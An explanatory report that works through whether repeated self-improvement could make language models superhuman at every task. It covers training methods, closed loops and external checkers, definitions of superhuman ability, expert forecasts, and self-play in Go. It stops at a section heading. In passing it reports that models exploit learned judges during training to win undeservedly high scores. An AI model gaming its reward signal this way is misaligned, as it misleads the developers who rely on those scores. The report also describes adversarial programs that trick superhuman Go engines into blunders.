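# Can Repeated Self-Improvement Make a Language Model Superhuman at Every Task?

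## How language models are trained, and three kinds of self-improvement

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and predicts how it continues. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models. Self-improvement loosely refers to processes in which a model helps make itself or its successor more capable. For example, a model may solve practice problems and then train on its own best solutions, or it may write part of the software that trains its successor. The process can then repeat with the improved model.

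Some researchers think that enough rounds of self-improvement could take a language model past human ability. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, a useful survey of the field by Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), gives two reasons for the interest. Expert-written training data is expensive and hard to produce in bulk. People can also usefully correct a model only while they know better than it does, so their feedback becomes less useful as the model catches up with them. How far repetition can go depends on the process being repeated, and some terms are needed to distinguish these processes.

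### From predicting text to solving problems

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) uses the example "I really like chocolate", where the model receives "I really like" and is scored on how much probability it gave to "chocolate". Training adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers (often billions of them) that determine its predictions, so that it gives the actual next token a little more probability in future.

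Developers first do this with billions or trillions of examples, in a stage they call pretraining. Pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The result is a base model.

Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts text that it did not see in training. For each token in such a text, take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm, and average over all $N$ tokens:

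$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(\text{token}_i \mid \text{earlier tokens})$$

If the model gave "chocolate" a probability of 20%, that token adds 1.61 to the sum. At 50% it adds 0.69, and at 100% it adds nothing, so lower is better. This quantity is also called "cross-entropy loss" or "log-perplexity". Two models can be compared on it only if they are tested on the same text. For this reason, OpenAI used one fixed dataset from its own code when it released figures for 13 of its base models in November 2026, as *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes.

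Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, considers this number very important. He argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most other techniques in modern AI only use intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. Raschka is a little more reserved. He notes that the loss measures prediction and not success at tasks, though he finds it fascinating how well it still tracks performance in practice. Researchers also fit formulas, known as scaling laws, that relate the loss to model size, the amount of data and computing power.

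A base model continues text, which is not the same as being helpful. Given a question, it may well produce four more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. Developers therefore train it further, and this second stage is post-training. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a handbook on the subject, divides it into three methods according to where the lesson comes from:

- Supervised fine-tuning shows the model examples to imitate, such as questions followed by good answers.
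- Preference tuning rewards the outputs that people prefer. For example, people pick the better of two replies to a complaint, and a second model often learns to predict their choices and so can score new replies.
- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards leaves the judging to a program, which might run a piece of code against a set of tests.

The last of these matters most in this report. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines it, an output earns a positive reward if it is correct and zero otherwise. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at 17 × 24 and three reach the correct answer, 408. Training then makes the reasoning in those three attempts more likely and the reasoning in the other five less likely. If all eight attempts fail, they all earn zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Verma calls this the cold-start problem.

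The Chinese company DeepSeek used this method to train the model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For mathematics problems, the model had to put its final answer in a set format, such as a box, so that a simple rule could compare it with the correct answer. For programming problems, a compiler checked the model's code. The developers kept learned judges out of this part of the training because they had seen models exploit such judges in long training runs and get undeservedly high scores.

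The example of eight attempts works because models usually pick each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities they assign. This is sampling, and it means that the same question can get a right answer on Monday and a wrong one on Tuesday. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers to a problem is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

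and the score on a whole test is the average over its problems. A model that solves a problem only 5% of the time has a pass@64 of about 96% on it. Pass@1 is thus a measure of reliability, and pass@k for a large *k* is closer to a measure of what lies within the model's reach at all.

Pass@1 and pass@*k* can move in opposite directions, which is why *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports scores for values of *k* from 1 to 256. A model that solves each of two problems in 10% of attempts has a pass@1 of 10% and a pass@64 of 99.9%. If training raises its success rate to 90% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second, pass@1 rises to 45% and pass@64 falls to 50%. The model is now clearly better for someone who wants one good answer, but perhaps not for someone who hopes to use its rare successes as the next round's training data.

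*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives two cautions about pass@k. First, a model that never succeeds in a finite number of attempts may still have a nonzero chance of success. Second, pass@k describes repeated sampling from the current model, so it does not predict or bound what the model could do after more training.

### Three processes under one name

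Researchers define "self-improvement" very differently. Yang and colleagues require that the process run without continuous human annotation or correction, and that each round build on the last. They explicitly allow outside help, such as teacher models and automatic checkers. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more narrowly, for improvement that does not rely on external data.

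Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, sort the meanings of "self-improvement" by what the process can change: the weights, the training data, the objective, the architecture or the whole code. Their list runs from ordinary training to a system that designs its own successors. It also includes metaphorical or rhetorical uses, mostly in the media and industry.

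Whether repeated self-improvement leads to superhuman ability depends mostly on where the model's mistakes are detected and what changes from one round to the next. These two factors divide self-improvement into three kinds.

In a **closed loop**, the model both produces the answers and judges them. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) describes a strict version, which starts with a model and a set of problems without answers. Everything else must come from the model. The main test uses puzzles in which each person either always lies or always tells the truth, and the solver must work out who is who. The model writes several solutions to a puzzle and then, under different instructions, votes several times on whether each solution is correct. With a threshold of 60%, a solution counts as good if at least 60% of the votes accept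 it and bad if at least 60% reject it. The researchers discard the rest. Training then makes the good solutions more likely relative to the bad ones.

This can work only if the model's judgements carry some information that its answers lack, and Sun and colleagues conjecture that the gains come from just such a gap between judging and solving. Some methods close the loop even further. Yang and colleagues describe one, Self-Alignment Optimization, in which the model also invents the prompts, by playing the parts of various characters. (They use "closed-loop" for their whole scheme, including cases where a teacher or a checker helps. The strict sense of Qi and colleagues is more useful here, because it isolates what a model can do with nothing to correct it.)

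**Self-training with an external checker.** The model writes the answers, but something outside it separates the good ones from the bad. A simple example is the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), as described in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025). In each round, the model answers a batch of questions, a reward function marks each answer 1 or 0, the trainers discard the answers marked 0, and the model trains on the rest with the same next-token objective as in pretraining. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards also belongs in this category.

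The checker may give only a yes or no for each answer, but the model could not have reliably made that judgment itself. A laboratory experiment or a human expert can also serve as the checker, but both are far slower than software, which limits the number of rounds that are practical.

**Research on the successor.** The model does some of an AI researcher's work, which changes how developers build the next model. For example, a model might propose a new rule for adjusting weights, train two small models, one with the old rule and one with the new, and compare their losses. If the new rule gives a lower loss, the developers use it in their next large training run. The successor benefits from a better training method without having to train on any text the older model wrote, and experiments test whether the method works.

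### Cases that are hard to place

Some common practices fit none of the three kinds, or fit one only in part.

A model can draft an answer, criticise it and write a better one. Yang and colleagues' survey counts this as a form of self-improvement, under refining answers at the time of use. The survey's other categories are acquiring data, selecting data, updating the model, and an automated evaluation that runs throughout. Revision may make the final answer much better than the draft, but it doesn't change the model's weights, so the next conversation begins with the same model. On the definitions above, revision is therefore a better use of the model, not an improvement to it.

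It becomes self-training once somebody trains on the results. In one experiment, Qi and colleagues train on pairs made up of a draft that the model rejected and a revision that it approved. The loop is still closed because the same model judged both.

Training a small model on a larger model's outputs is called distillation. The survey covers many examples, some of them impressive. Yang and colleagues report that Phi-4, trained almost entirely on text from GPT-4, matched or beat its teacher on some reasoning benchmarks. This is not self-training, because the data came from a different, stronger model, and repeating the step indefinitely would require ever stronger teachers. Some developers want to avoid distillation. Microsoft AI (2026) lists "learned, not inherited" capabilities as a design principle for its model MAI-Thinking-1.

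A model that writes its own test problems and has a code interpreter run them is self-training with an external checker. If the problem is to predict what a short program prints, the interpreter determines the correct answer whatever the model predicts, so the system isn't closed even though the model writes the problems. Weston and Foerster list one such system, Absolute Zero, among those that learn from self-generated tasks.

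However, the interpreter cannot tell whether the problem was worth posing. If the model writes both a program to meet a request in plain English and the tests for that program, a successful run shows that the program passes the tests, but only the model has judged whether the tests capture the request. Such a system is partly closed, and errors can build up unnoticed in the closed part. Weston and Foerster therefore call the quality and correctness of the tasks an open problem for the whole approach.

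Lastly, a company's staff may use a model to write training code. By the survey's definition this is hardly self-improvement, since people steer it throughout. Weston and Foerster would call it "co-improvement" if the people and the model do research together, which they argue is faster and safer than full automation. In this report it counts as research on the successor, because the model's work changes how the company builds the next model. People's share of the work ranges from that of a programmer who accepts an occasional suggestion to that of a manager who sets a goal and reads the results a week later. The larger their share, the less of the progress one can credit to the model.

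Much of the disagreement about self-improvement comes from treating evidence about one kind as evidence about another. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) reports an experiment in which a system had to recover the hidden mechanism behind its data. Accuracy stayed nearly flat over repeated cycles of closed self-training, but reached 99% with an independent verifier, about 45 percentage points higher. Results also vary among closed loops. The best one that Qi and colleagues tried on a small model raised its accuracy on their puzzles from 31.0% to 44.8%, and they warn that systems with tools, stronger verifiers or several models might do better.

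A closed loop that stalls is weak evidence that a model able to run its own code would stall too. Rapid gains in mathematics, where a proof checker catches every error, are weak evidence that models will get better at writing novels. Research on successor models could keep producing better ones even if every closed loop stalled after three rounds, and a company whose models speed up its research hasn't shown that any of them can teach itself.

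## What "superhuman at all tasks" means, and what surveys have found

According to the argument from repeated self-improvement, some future system will be better than humans at every task. People who disagree about whether or when this will happen often have different events in mind, because "better than humans" and "every task" can each mean several things.

### Better than whom, and at what?

The lowest standard is the median adult, which is a very low one for specialised work. The median adult can't read a chest X-ray or translate from Hungarian, so a system that does either badly already exceeds it. The best human expert at each task is a much higher standard, and the best organisation with all its tools is higher still. No single person can design an airliner, so a system could beat every individual at that task and still be much worse at it than Airbus.

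The range of tasks varies just as much. Some definitions cover most work that employers pay for, some cover everything a person can do by thinking, and some include physical tasks such as plumbing. Whether physical tasks count matters a lot for language models, which would need a robot to do them. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises the forecasting site Metaculus's definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI, loosely a system as capable as a person at every kind of task) as both too strict and too loose. It is too strict because it includes robotics, which currently lags behind other abilities. It is too loose because it leaves out pursuing goals over long periods and having new scientific insights, so a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

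The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, defined a superintelligence as a mind whose cognitive performance greatly exceeds that of humans in "virtually all domains of interest". "Greatly" means that narrowly beating the best expert isn't enough, but "virtually" permits a few failures and "cognitive" excludes physical work such as plumbing. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* uses a milder version, in which the system only has to exceed the best humans in nearly all cognitive domains.

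In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented Levels of AGI, a scale rather than a single threshold, which rates systems on how well they perform and how general they are. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces part of the scale. Level 0 is no AI, Level 4 ("Virtuoso") is at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults, and Level 5 ("Superhuman") means outperforming 100% of humans. The chess computer Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo count as Virtuoso, but only as narrow systems. No general system had reached that level. A follow-up from the company, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), proposes a list of the important aspects of human cognition that an AGI should be able to match, so that researchers can measure progress on each.

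The best-known surveys use another milestone, "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI). Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues define it in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to ignore aspects of a task where being human is itself an advantage, such as eligibility for a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". HLMI includes physical tasks, so it is broader than Bostrom's superintelligence. It also requires machines to be cheaper than people, so a machine that drafted better contracts than any lawyer at ten times the price would not qualify. It is unclear whether "human workers" means typical workers or the best ones.

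### Three hard cases

If "superhuman" means better than humans, no system can be superhuman at literally every task, because humans can already do some tasks perfectly. A child can learn to play noughts and crosses without mistakes, and two players who make no mistakes always draw, so no machine can do better than that child against a perfect opponent.

This is easy to repair. For a task $t$, let $A(t)$ be the system's score, $H(t)$ the best human expert's score and $C(t)$ the highest possible score. The claim should then be that, for every task,

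$$A(t) \ge H(t), \quad \text{and} \quad A(t) > H(t) \ \text{ whenever } \ H(t) < C(t).$$

In words, the system never does worse than the best human, and it does better wherever there is room to.

Go is a harder case because $A(t)$ may not be a single number. KataGo is a Go program that plays far better than any human champion. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs solely to beat it, and these won more than 97% of their games. They won by tricking KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. The same attack worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts could learn it and consistently beat the programs without a computer's help. KataGo stayed vulnerable even after it was trained to defend against the attack.

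KataGo is superhuman at Go against people who play as strong players normally do, but not against someone who has studied the attack. Because people needed a specially trained program to find the weakness, it seems fair to discount the defeats when comparing KataGo with an unaided expert. It doesn't seem fair when the comparison is with the best organisation and its tools, since that includes a research team with a cluster of computers. The distinction also matters outside games, because a criminal who wants to get past an automated fraud detector will look for a similar weakness, and the detector's average accuracy is little evidence of whether it has one.

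People can't even agree on what $A(t)$ measures for poetry. A game of Go has a winner, but readers may never agree on which of two poems is better, and a reader may later change their mind. Suppose most readers preferred a model's sonnets in a blind comparison while most critics preferred a living poet's. The model would be superhuman by one standard and not the other, and more data wouldn't settle which standard is right. Some readers also care who wrote a poem, because they want to hear about grief from someone who has grieved. The jury clause in the definition of HLMI might exclude this part of a poem's value, though it's hard to say how much would remain.

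### Why "all" is fragile

If a system has a 99.9% chance of beating the best experts at any given task, and the tasks are independent, the chance that it beats them at all of 1,000 tasks is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. For 10,000 tasks, it is less than 0.01%. Real tasks are not independent (a system that is good at algebra is probably good at geometry too), so the true chances would be higher. Still, a system that fails at even one task is not superhuman at all tasks, and the longer the list of tasks, the more likely such a failure is.

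A single task at which the model is not superhuman would refute the claim, but such a refutation may not matter much. A system that surpassed the best scientists, engineers and strategists but wrote mediocre sonnets would change the world about as much as one that also wrote good sonnets.

However, some exceptions matter a great deal. If machines become superhuman at 99 of a project's 100 steps but people still need a year for the last one, the project will take at least a year no matter how fast the other steps become. "Nearly all" is therefore as important as "all" only if no other work depends on the exceptions.

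The conclusion has a strict version and a weaker one. The strict version is the pair of inequalities above, applied to every task, including physical ones. The weaker version is that a system beats the best human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks, including those that most other work depends on. A lost game of Go counts against the strict version but has little effect on the weaker one.

### What researchers expect

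Most surveys collect forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive by any route, so they are more relevant to the conclusion than to the argument from repeated self-improvement. The table gives the year by which respondents thought the milestone had a 50% chance of being met.

| Date of survey | Respondents | Milestone | 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2019 | AI and machine learning researchers | Machines can do "every or almost every task" that humans can do now | 2060 |
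| 2022 | 738 AI researchers | HLMI | 2060 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers, of whom 1,714 supplied the HLMI forecasts | HLMI | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 AI researchers | HLMI | 2042 |
| Around the end of 2024 | 421 volunteers, mostly with some AI experience | HLMI | 2030 |
| April–May 2026 | AI experts on a forecasting panel | AGI, as defined below | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |

The 2019 figure is from *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). The next three rows come from a series of surveys that AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research project, has run since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the newest survey, much of which Grace already considered outdated when its results came out in September 2026. The surveys before 2025 are best read as a history of opinion, and forecasts haven't moved steadily towards earlier dates. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*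 (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a median estimate of even odds by 2040–2050, close to the latest figures from AI Impacts.

Wording has a large effect on the answers. Grace and colleagues also asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation*. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation, and this milestone shouldn't come later than HLMI. Yet in 2023 respondents put it at 2116, 69 years after HLMI. The 2022 figure was 2164, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). The answers about tasks and occupations are so inconsistent that they probably don't both reflect a settled view of the future.

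AI Impacts also asked about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI that improves AI sets off very rapid progress. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace et al., 2017) reports the first round, a 2016 survey with 352 respondents that included three questions on the subject. The median estimate was 10% for the chance that AI will be vastly better than humans at all tasks within two years of HLMI, and 20% for the chance of an explosive improvement in technology worldwide in the same period.

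Newer evidence comes from smaller groups. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews in August and September 2025 with 25 leading researchers from universities and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Twenty of them named automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees agreed that recursive improvement was possible but disagreed about when it might come, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. This split is hard to interpret, because people at the companies see unreleased models and internal results but also have more reason to believe in their employers' plans.

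The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study with a more precise question: might AI progress speed up so much that six years' worth, measured by the pace of 2018–2024, happens in two? AI forecasting experts gave this a median chance of 20%. Superforecasters, who are generalists with an excellent record of predicting other events, gave it 8%. Forecasters' estimates rose to 18% for scenarios in which AI beats human researchers at month-long projects. (Presumably this means the superforecasters, as the AI specialists began above that.)

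Many sceptics cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. In the report of its presidential panel, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed (AAAI, 2025). Of the 475 respondents, 67% were academics and 19% worked in companies (van der Weij, *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*).

This is real evidence of doubt, but the question is narrow. Somebody who expects AGI in 2032 from a method that nobody has invented yet would also answer "very unlikely". If models help to invent that method, the sceptical answer and the argument from self-improvement could both be right. The sample also leans towards academics, whom Field and colleagues found more doubtful. The report appeared in March 2025, before the past year and a half of progress.

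The newest large set of forecasts comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers its eighth wave, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

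- It can outperform a 90th-percentile professional, judged by 2025 performance, in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The panelists then estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert said 80%. If it happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. Multiplying the experts' numbers gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050, though these products are approximate because they combine medians of separate answers.

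This milestone is much easier than the strict conclusion. It leaves out physical work, allows the system to fail a tenth of tasks, and compares it with a very good professional instead of the best one alive. It also seems easier than HLMI in most respects, yet the panel's date is eight years later than the 2042 that AI researchers gave for HLMI at the end of 2024. This may be partly because of who answered and partly because the system must be on sale and a majority of the panel must accept it as AGI. Whatever the cause, a gap of this size between two such surveys is very weak evidence about AI.

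In an earlier wave, panelists estimated what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress at the end of 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks. The average answer was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of the scenario. But a panelist who was certain that the scenario would not happen could also have answered 23%, if they expected that share of the panel to choose it anyway.

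### How earlier forecasts turned out

Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2050, but forecasts for 2025 and 2026 have come due. The 421 volunteers in the table above took part in a survey by AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results at the end of that year:

| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
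|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine learning problems (human experts' baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing real problems in software | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

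The benchmark forecasts were pretty good, with Cybench the main exception. The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. Epoch AI thinks this is only partly because the survey's starting figure was some months old.

These people were unusually bullish about AI, and more cautious groups did worse. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several groups' forecasts with about 18 months of progress and concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Todd joined the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in August 2025 and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's predictions. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

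The panel has also had trouble keeping up with AI progress since then. In the spring 2026 wave, it forecast the longest software tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the evaluation organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

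Forecasters have also sometimes expected progress too soon. In *AI 2027*, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, superintelligence arrives in 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later revised to 75%. Todd finds that leaders of AI companies were also slightly too optimistic, as what they expected in six months tended to take between six and 18. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

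AI Futures Project has since moved its forecast dates earlier again. In August 2026, its most bullish member gave even odds of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029, meaning, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the best human researchers in the world and no AI. By November, after new evidence that AI was speeding up work at Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all thought that such an AI would likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down.

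This record is weak evidence about the longer forecasts, because people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and disagree completely about what follows from them. In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate on short-term questions as those who expected it later, so their results give little reason to trust one group's date over the other's.

Forecasts that miss by several decades are more informative. In the December 2024 survey by AI Impacts, the median researcher expected AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. (Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize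 problem by the end of 2027.) An error of 28 years is a good reason to suspect that the same researchers' date for HLMI, 2042, is too late. But a mathematical proof is either right or wrong, and a computer can often check which. Forecasters have no comparable record on tasks like poetry, where success is a matter of judgement, and the strict conclusion covers those tasks too.

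## The argument from repeated improvement, premise by premise

Surveys give dates but rarely reasons. The main reason to expect a model to outgrow its human teachers is a simple thought: if a model can make itself a little better once, it can presumably do so again. In its strongest form, the argument needs only small gains in each round. It has five premises:

- P1: A model can obtain training data that is better than its present average output.
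- P2: Training on such data makes the model better, and the gains continue over many rounds.
- P3: The process reaches abilities that neither the base model nor the human record contained.
- P4: There is enough data and computing power for all the rounds this takes.
- P5: All of this holds for every task.

The strict conclusion follows if all five premises are true and the abilities in P3 surpass those of the best human experts. The last condition matters because a new ability isn't always a better one. A model might discover a way of proving theorems that no human has used and still prove fewer of them than a good mathematician.

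Someone who only wants to show that models will become superhuman at many tasks can drop P5. They can probably drop P3 too, since a model can beat every expert without any new ability. Radiologists get tired, so a model that always read scans as well as the best radiologist does when rested would beat that radiologist over a year. The weaker conclusion also requires only weaker versions of P2 and P4. If a model is already close to the best experts at a task, two or three rounds that use little compute might be enough. But self-training always requires P1, because a model can't learn from data that is no better than its average output.

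### From ultraintelligent machines to seed AI

The idea is much older than language models. *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959) suggested that people could have a capable enough machine design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) turned this into an argument. It defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design an even better one. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) quotes Good's conclusion that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

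Good's machine is already better than people at everything intellectual when the intelligence explosion begins. The argument from self-training starts with a model that is worse than people at many things, so it needs more premises to conclude that the model will become better than people at everything.

Good's reasoning also depends on the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. It plays much the same role as P2. Chalmers finds it fairly plausible, partly because small differences in ability between people, such as Alan Turing and an average person, can lead to large differences in what they design. He also points out that an ability can amplify itself without improving others. For instance, programming ability might grow enormously without much growth in wisdom,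 and P5 would then be false.

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term "seed AI" for a system that starts this process by rewriting its own source code, according to LessWrong's *Seed AI*. Yudkowsky (2001) discussed the idea at length in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, and Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* traces the phrase "recursive self-improvement" to his work from that year. Forethought uses the phrase broadly, even for cases where humans do almost all the work or the gains soon shrink to nothing. Yudkowsky (2013) proposed in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that all sides write down curves for the return on "cognitive reinvestment", so that past evidence could count against some of the curves.

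In this report's terms, Good and Yudkowsky had research on the successor in mind. Neither needed a premise about training data, because their machines would improve the design itself. P1 became important once programs could learn by playing games against themselves.

### Why self-play worked in Go

DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, at the board game Go in March 2016. AlphaGo had first learned to imitate human games. The computer scientist Satinder Singh said in Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own* (2017) that a program that learns to imitate humans can at best imitate humans.

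AlphaGo Zero, the next version, used no human games at all. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a loop with five steps:

1. A neural network, which starts with random weights, takes in a board position. It outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win.
2. Before each move, the program looks ahead along 1,600 lines of play and spends most of its effort on promising ones. This search usually picks much stronger moves than the network would pick alone.
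3. The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends, and the rules determine the winner.
4. Training adjusts the network so that it better predicts the moves the search chose and who won.
5. The improved network guides a stronger search, which produces better games for the next round.

P1 is true here because of the search. After the longest training run, the network alone had an Elo rating of 3,055, and the same network with search had 5,185. Even a 200-point gap gives the stronger player a 75% chance of winning, so the data from the search was far better than the network's own play.

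P2 and P3 also held. Silver and Hassabis (2017) write in *AlphaGo Zero* that each round made the program slightly better and gave it better games to learn from. After three days and 4.9 million games, the program beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. It also found, and came to prefer, corner sequences that human professionals hadn't known. For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design to imitate human experts. That network predicted professionals' moves better, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours.

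A more general version, AlphaZero, then learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero overtook the champion chess program, Stockfish, after four hours of training and the champion shogi program, Elmo, in under two. Training was this fast partly because 5,000 specialised chips were generating games. *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that one method could be both general and strong. However, the researchers trained a separate copy for each game, and the copy that mastered chess could not play Go. AlphaZero is therefore evidence that one method can work for several tasks, which is less than P5 requires.

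Several features of Go made this possible:

- The rules are exact. The program knows every legal move and the position that results, so its search never rests on a false belief about how the game works.
- Every game has a certain winner. Human scoring conventions can be ambiguous if play stops early, so the researchers used a scoring rule that gives a definite result for any final position. The network may misjudge a position halfway through, but the result will expose the mistake.
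- Simulation is almost free. A move took about 0.4 seconds, and a lost game cost nothing except computing time.
- The opponent is always well matched. A beginner who plays only against champions loses every game and learns little about which moves were good. A program that plays itself always faces an opponent of its own strength.

Silver and colleagues note that their approach applies most directly to games in which one side's win is the other's loss and neither side has hidden information. Most uses of language are not like this, though some are closer than others:

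| Feature | Go | Proving theorems with a proof checker | Legal advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rules | Yes | Yes | Only in part, since courts interpret the law |
| Certain result | Yes | Yes for a finished proof, but a failed attempt leaves the question open | Rarely, and sometimes only years later |
| Nearly free simulation | Yes | Yes | No, since nobody can rerun a case with different advice |
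| Well-matched opponent | Yes | No, so problems of the right difficulty must come from somewhere | Only if a model can realistically play the other side's lawyer |

Two copies of a model could argue a case against each other indefinitely, and they would be well matched. But no rule determines which copy argued better, so a third copy might have to judge.

AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go in the sense that it had no human teacher, but its training was not a closed loop, because the rules of Go determined the winner of every game and the program could not change them.

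### When the model is also the judge

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), at Meta and New York University, tried to do without such a judge. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* starts from the idea that superhuman systems will need "superhuman feedback", which human graders can't provide. They therefore had the model grade its own answers, hoping that the grading would improve as the answers did.

The researchers started with Llama 2 70B, one of Meta's base models, and trained it on 3,200 human-written examples of good answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. In each round after that, the model wrote four responses to each new prompt and scored each response out of five three times, and the researchers averaged the scores. They then paired the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt and used preference tuning to make the model more likely to produce responses like the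 higher-scoring one. In the main experiments, a separate, fixed model wrote the prompts, so the process was not completely self-contained.

The researchers then compared the model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, using GPT-4 as the judge. The model won 9.94% of comparisons before any self-training, 15.38% after one round and 20.44% after two. It also got better at grading, as measured by agreement with human rankings. This is modest evidence for P1 and for the start of P2.

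If anything, it is evidence against P3. The model did not improve at mathematics or logical reasoning, and Yuan and colleagues conclude that their method mainly helps a model make better use of its existing knowledge. They also expect the effect to level off in realistic settings.

A follow-up method, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), trains the judge directly by adding a "meta-judge" that grades the model's gradings. The reason for training the judge, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), is that a judge that stops improving limits the quality of the feedback, and the model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. But the meta-judge is the same model, so an error that the model makes when answering, judging and meta-judging will go unnoticed.

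### Schaul's three conditions

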